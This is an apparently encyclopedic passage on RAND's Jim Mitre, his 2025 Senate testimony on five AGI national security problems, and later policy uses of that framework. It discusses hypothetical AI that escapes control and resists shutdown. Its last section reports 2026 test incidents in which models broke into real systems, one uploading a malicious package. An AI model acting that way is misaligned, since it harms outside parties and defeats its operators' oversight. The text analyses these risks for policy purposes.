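Donors can still affect which questions RAND can study. Open Philanthropy made its gifts under a program on potential risks from advanced AI, and without such money RAND might have had far fewer people working on AGI. The Washington Examiner made a similar point about a different think tank, arguing that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so they can give a view more weight in Washington without telling anyone what to write. If Mitre's duties as head of the division matched those in the 2026 advertisement, he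 was responsible for both donor relations and the quality of the research.

### Matan Chorev and Mitre's present post

Mitre stopped leading the division when he became chief research officer in January 2026. On March 12, RAND appointed Matan Chorev to succeed him. Chorev had been the division's deputy director since March 2025 and had previously helped run the State Department's policy planning staff, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

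Mitre's new responsibilities extend well beyond security. RAND's seven research divisions cover health, education, homeland security, the Army, the Air Force, national security and global risks.

Mitre almost certainly still oversees the AGI work too. When RAND advertised for his successor, it wrote that the division's head would report to the "Senior Vice President for Research & Analysis." Mitre's title is slightly different, but the only other senior vice president RAND lists, Eric Peltz, runs finance and operations. By early 2026 the AGI initiative had its own center, with Predd as director, and in February Predd and Mitre gave a webinar on its research.

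## The five hard problems and the 2025 Senate testimony

In March 2025, Mitre asked two senators to imagine that a leading AI company had announced a model that could do the work of a million computer programmers "at the touch of a button," each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He asked what the US government would do. Anyone with that much skilled labor could hunt for flaws in an enemy's networks, or repair their own networks, far faster than existing cyber forces can. Mitre warned that this could upset the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace.

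Mitre submitted written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity on March 25. It drew on a paper that he and Joel Predd had published in February. Both were titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre treated AGI as uncertain but plausible enough to plan for, as the AGI initiative's other work did.

### The five problems

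Mitre starts with wonder weapons, capabilities that emerge suddenly and give a decisive advantage to whoever has them first. His example is a "splendid first cyber strike," in which AGI finds and exploits so many weaknesses in an enemy's defenses that the enemy can't strike back in cyberspace. The phrase echoes Cold War nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike meant destroying the other side's weapons before it could retaliate. In his June 2025 talk, Mitre also gave the example of a tool that could accurately predict how complex situations would turn out. According to NSI, he said no such tools existed yet.

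AGI could cause a systemic shift in power without any single decisive weapon if armed forces adopt it on a large scale and it changes which kinds of force win. Mitre says it might change the balance between hiders and finders, precision and mass, and centralized and decentralized command. Submarines, for instance, survive by hiding, so a navy that relies on them would suffer if AGI could find them in sensor data. He doesn't predict which side would gain in each case, but he says countries better prepared for the change could become much more influential.

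The problem of empowered nonexperts concerns people who lack the skill to make a dangerous weapon. Mitre calls AGI a possible "malicious mentor" that could explain each step to them and put it in context, which a textbook can't do. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. But he thinks the practical barriers are falling too, partly because AI agents may be able to carry out some of the tasks.

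Artificial entities with agency are AI systems independent enough to count as actors in world politics. Mitre imagines an AGI with advanced programming skills that "breaks out of the box" and operates across the internet beyond human control. It might be misaligned, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its designers or operators, and cause unintended harm. In the extreme case, it would resist being shut down because that would keep it from reaching its objective.

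Instability comes from the race to build AGI, which could lead to war even if nobody builds it. Mitre compares the race to the nuclear arms race. Like Karl Mueller, he argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, and that a misjudgment could lead to an arms buildup or a preemptive attack.

### How solving one problem can worsen another

Mitre's main point about strategy is that the government can't deal with these problems one at a time, because progress on one may undermine progress on another, as the cyber strike example shows.

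If American intelligence agencies reported that a Chinese laboratory was close to a model that could disable almost any network, the obvious response would be for the United States to build one first, through a secret program run at full speed. If the program worked, China couldn't surprise the United States with the weapon.

China's leaders, however, would see new data centers and notice that leading researchers had stopped publishing, but they would not know how far the program had got. If they guessed that the United States was months away from being able to disable their forces, they might decide that waiting was dangerous and sabotage the data centers or attack. The American program would then have reduced the danger of a Chinese wonder weapon but increased the danger of war. It might also make loss of control more likely, if the developers cut back on testing to save time. Publishing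 more about the program could reassure China, but it could also help China or a terrorist group copy the work.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models this trap mathematically, with the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons or the chance of a preemptive strike strengthens the incentive to compete. So does repeated play, although it makes cooperation easier in many such games. Such results depend on the gains and losses the modeler assigns to each outcome, so they show how a race could go wrong but not how likely that is.

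### Being first or adopting well

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts rest on different ideas about how technology changes the balance of power. The first country to develop a wonder weapon wins. But in his account of systemic shifts, Mitre argues that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough.

That is close to the 2018 strategy's claim that success goes to the country that integrates a new technology better, which Mitre repeated in his 2019 slides. In his testimony, however, he cites Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* for the idea, not the strategy. He could have taken it from the book, from his work on the strategy at the Pentagon, or from both. He and Horowitz later edited Kreps and colleagues' essays on the AGI race.

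The 2018 strategy stated the idea as a general rule, but by 2025 Mitre treated it as the usual pattern, to which AGI might be an exception. If adoption decides the outcome, the government should spend on training, networks and faster purchasing, and it can tolerate a Chinese laboratory being a few months ahead. But if AGI produces a wonder weapon, those months could decide the outcome. Mitre gives no way to tell in advance which will happen.

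### His answers to the senators

The hearing was about using AI in cyber operations, and the other two witnesses came from Scale AI and Cohere, companies that sell AI to governments. Only Mitre spoke about AGI, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).

Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican chairman, said the United States couldn't slow down without being overtaken and asked how it could keep the dangers in mind. Mitre agreed "wholeheartedly" that the country should stay at the forefront of AI, and suggested three things for the government to do.

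Officials should understand the current state of the technology, which is harder than usual because private companies are developing it. They should experiment with military uses, providing enough computing power and involving the people who would use the systems in the field. They should also plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. RAND has rehearsed such crises in its Day After AGI exercises, one of which dealt with a "robot insurgency."

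The military uses Mitre wanted the government to look for included a possible path to a wonder weapon. This makes sense for the United States, which would want to know about such a weapon before China did. But the search could also start the spiral described above, and Mitre didn't discuss how China might see it.

Jacky Rosen, the senior Democrat, asked how to write guardrails and benchmarks that reduce risk without stifling innovation. Mitre answered the part about benchmarks, saying that companies release models with "no user manual," so the government needs tests that show what each new model can do in cyberattack and defense, and whether it could help a nonexpert design a contagious and lethal bioweapon. He said whether to regulate the risks was a "separate question" and deferred to government on it.

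That is a normal position for a researcher at a nonpartisan institution, but it leaves out the decision that would make the tests useful. Someone would still have to be able to delay or restrict a model that turned out to be good at teaching people to make bioweapons. At the same hearing, Dan Tadross of Scale AI described a practical weakness of the tests, saying that models often score too well on public benchmarks because they have seen the questions in training. He recommended custom tests, which his company builds.

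Rounds then asked how closely people should supervise automated weapons. Mitre said that the Pentagon wants weapons that are effective in a particular situation, and that greater dependence on AI can create new vulnerabilities. He said planners should therefore ask how a system could go wrong, whether it needs a kill switch, and whether they could cut it off from other software if it "broke out." He didn't propose a rule for supervision. These safeguards suit a system that malfunctions, but they would be less reliable against the AGI in his extreme case, which has a reason to resist being turned off.

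Mitre criticized the Pentagon most sharply for not looking far enough ahead. He thought the department was right to protect America's lead in AI, but doubted that it understood what AI might be able to do in two to five years or how that would change war. He also said officials and companies had no systematic way to talk to each other, especially about classified matters.

### The habits of a defense planner

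Much of this resembles Mitre's work at the Pentagon, where he wrote planning scenarios. His hypothetical million programmers serve the same purpose. A planner can use a scenario without predicting that it will happen, so Mitre could take AGI seriously without giving a date for it.

He ended his statement with a proposal for the next NDS, which the Pentagon was about to write. He said the five problems could serve as a "rubric" for judging how well the strategy dealt with the possible emergence of AGI.

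This is a reasonable use for the list. A rubric can expose a strategy that covers Chinese wonder weapons but has no plan for an AI system that nobody controls. It can't show how much to spend on each problem, because Mitre's testimony contains no probabilities or ranking. He had helped write a strategy in 2018 that put China and Russia first and accepted more risk elsewhere, but he gave the senators five dangers in 2025 without saying which to accept. Officials would eventually have to choose, since he also believes that reducing one danger can increase another.

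The rubric would have been more useful if it had roughly ranked the problems by how soon each might arrive or how hard it would be to undo. Planners can do that even without reliable odds for AGI, which nobody had in early 2025. The uncertainty was still a reason not to rank them, since a false ranking could have led the government to ignore a serious problem.

### Later uses of the list

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published a month after Mitre and Predd's paper, has a shorter list of threats: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Mitre and Predd's empowered nonexperts fit under rogue actors, and their artificial entities fit under uncontrolled AI systems. Their other three problems all involve rival states, but separating them is useful because they call for different policies. A country might guard against a sudden cyber strike by hardening its networks, but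 that wouldn't help its army adopt AI or make a rival less afraid.

In *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, RAND researchers Chase and Marcellino (2025) examined where the two countries might fight, compete or work together on the five problems. They expect the prospect of AGI to increase tension, but argue that neither country can handle certain dangers alone, including terrorists with new weapons and autonomous AI agents that set off a crisis. They therefore think some cooperation would benefit both, though it would take deliberate diplomacy. According to a Longterm Wiki summary, they propose expert working groups, small confidence-building measures and "Track 1.5" dialogues, which bring officials together with outside experts. Unlike Mitre's testimony, their analysis considers which problems China might have its own reasons to help solve.

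*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses only part of the list, citing it for examples of the weapons expected by people who believe powerful AI will give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Mitre said only that AGI might produce such a weapon, and he listed four other problems, including the danger of racing to achieve AGI.

These works apply the framework without testing whether five is the right number or whether the problems are equally serious. In an August report, the think tank CNAS (2026) instead divided the US-China competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, or both do. This makes it easier to see when each of Mitre's problems would matter most. For example, instability could begin in the first phase, while adoption would matter most when both countries had AGI. CNAS cautions that the phases may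 blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival.

Mitre's co-author Predd moved closer to setting priorities in March 2026. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a security system that keeps rival powers stable enough to make that coexistence possible. If they are right, reducing instability is an early priority, because the work on artificial entities depends on it.

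### The 2026 strategy

The Pentagon published its new National Defense Strategy ten months after Mitre proposed his rubric. The public version mentions AI once, in a sentence on expanding arms production, according to DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026). Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told the outlet that a strategy that doesn't address technology "cedes the innovation race." The public text has almost nothing on any of the rubric's five problems.

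Counting mentions is a crude measure, though. Defense One's *Men lie, strategies lie—numbers don't* (2026) found only two mentions of AI in the 2018 summary and four in the 2022 strategy, so the drop is smaller than it sounds. The public text also gives little detail, as KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* points out, and the classified version may include more about AI.

The Pentagon also issued a separate AI strategy that month, which puts speed first, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. It addresses adoption, the part of Mitre's argument that the military finds easiest to act on. By February the department had reported 378 uses of AI. The auditors found its oversight of responsible use weaker, with too few suitable staff and unclear roles in the forum where officials are supposed to settle such issues.

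In July 2025, four months after the hearing, Rounds introduced a bill that came closer to what Mitre had proposed. *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee would study where AI was heading, what America's adversaries were doing and how the military should adopt AGI. Mitre had urged the Pentagon to look ahead in this way, but the bill doesn't mention him, and Rounds may have got the idea from others.

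A revised version became law that December, as recorded in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). Congress renamed the group the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and told it to consider how people could override AI systems, which bears directly on the problem of artificial entities. The committee was due to be set up by April 1, 2026, and must report by January 31, 2027. Congress did not ask it to examine whether US AI programs might frighten a rival into attacking, so its duties omit instability, the problem that could arise soonest.

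### AI models that left their tests

Evidence on artificial entities, which may have seemed the most speculative of the five problems in March 2025, came in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

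These incidents support part of Mitre's warning. AI models acted across real networks in ways their operators didn't intend, before anyone had built a system agreed to be AGI. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The rest of his scenario did not occur in the four cases. The models were pursuing tasks people had given them, through a connection people had left open by mistake. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and did not describe any model resisting shutdown. The incidents are therefore good evidence that capable AI can do unintended harm outside a test, but weak evidence that it will become an independent actor with aims of its own.

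They are also a real example of a remedy for one problem worsening another. Mitre had called for tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, so that the government would know the risks. To run such a test, a company has to give a model hacking tasks and room to attempt them, and a mistake in the setup can turn the test into an actual attack.

Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* that by August the White House was responding by working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc." Mitre had used the same term at the 2025 hearing to describe how the Pentagon and AI companies talked to each other.
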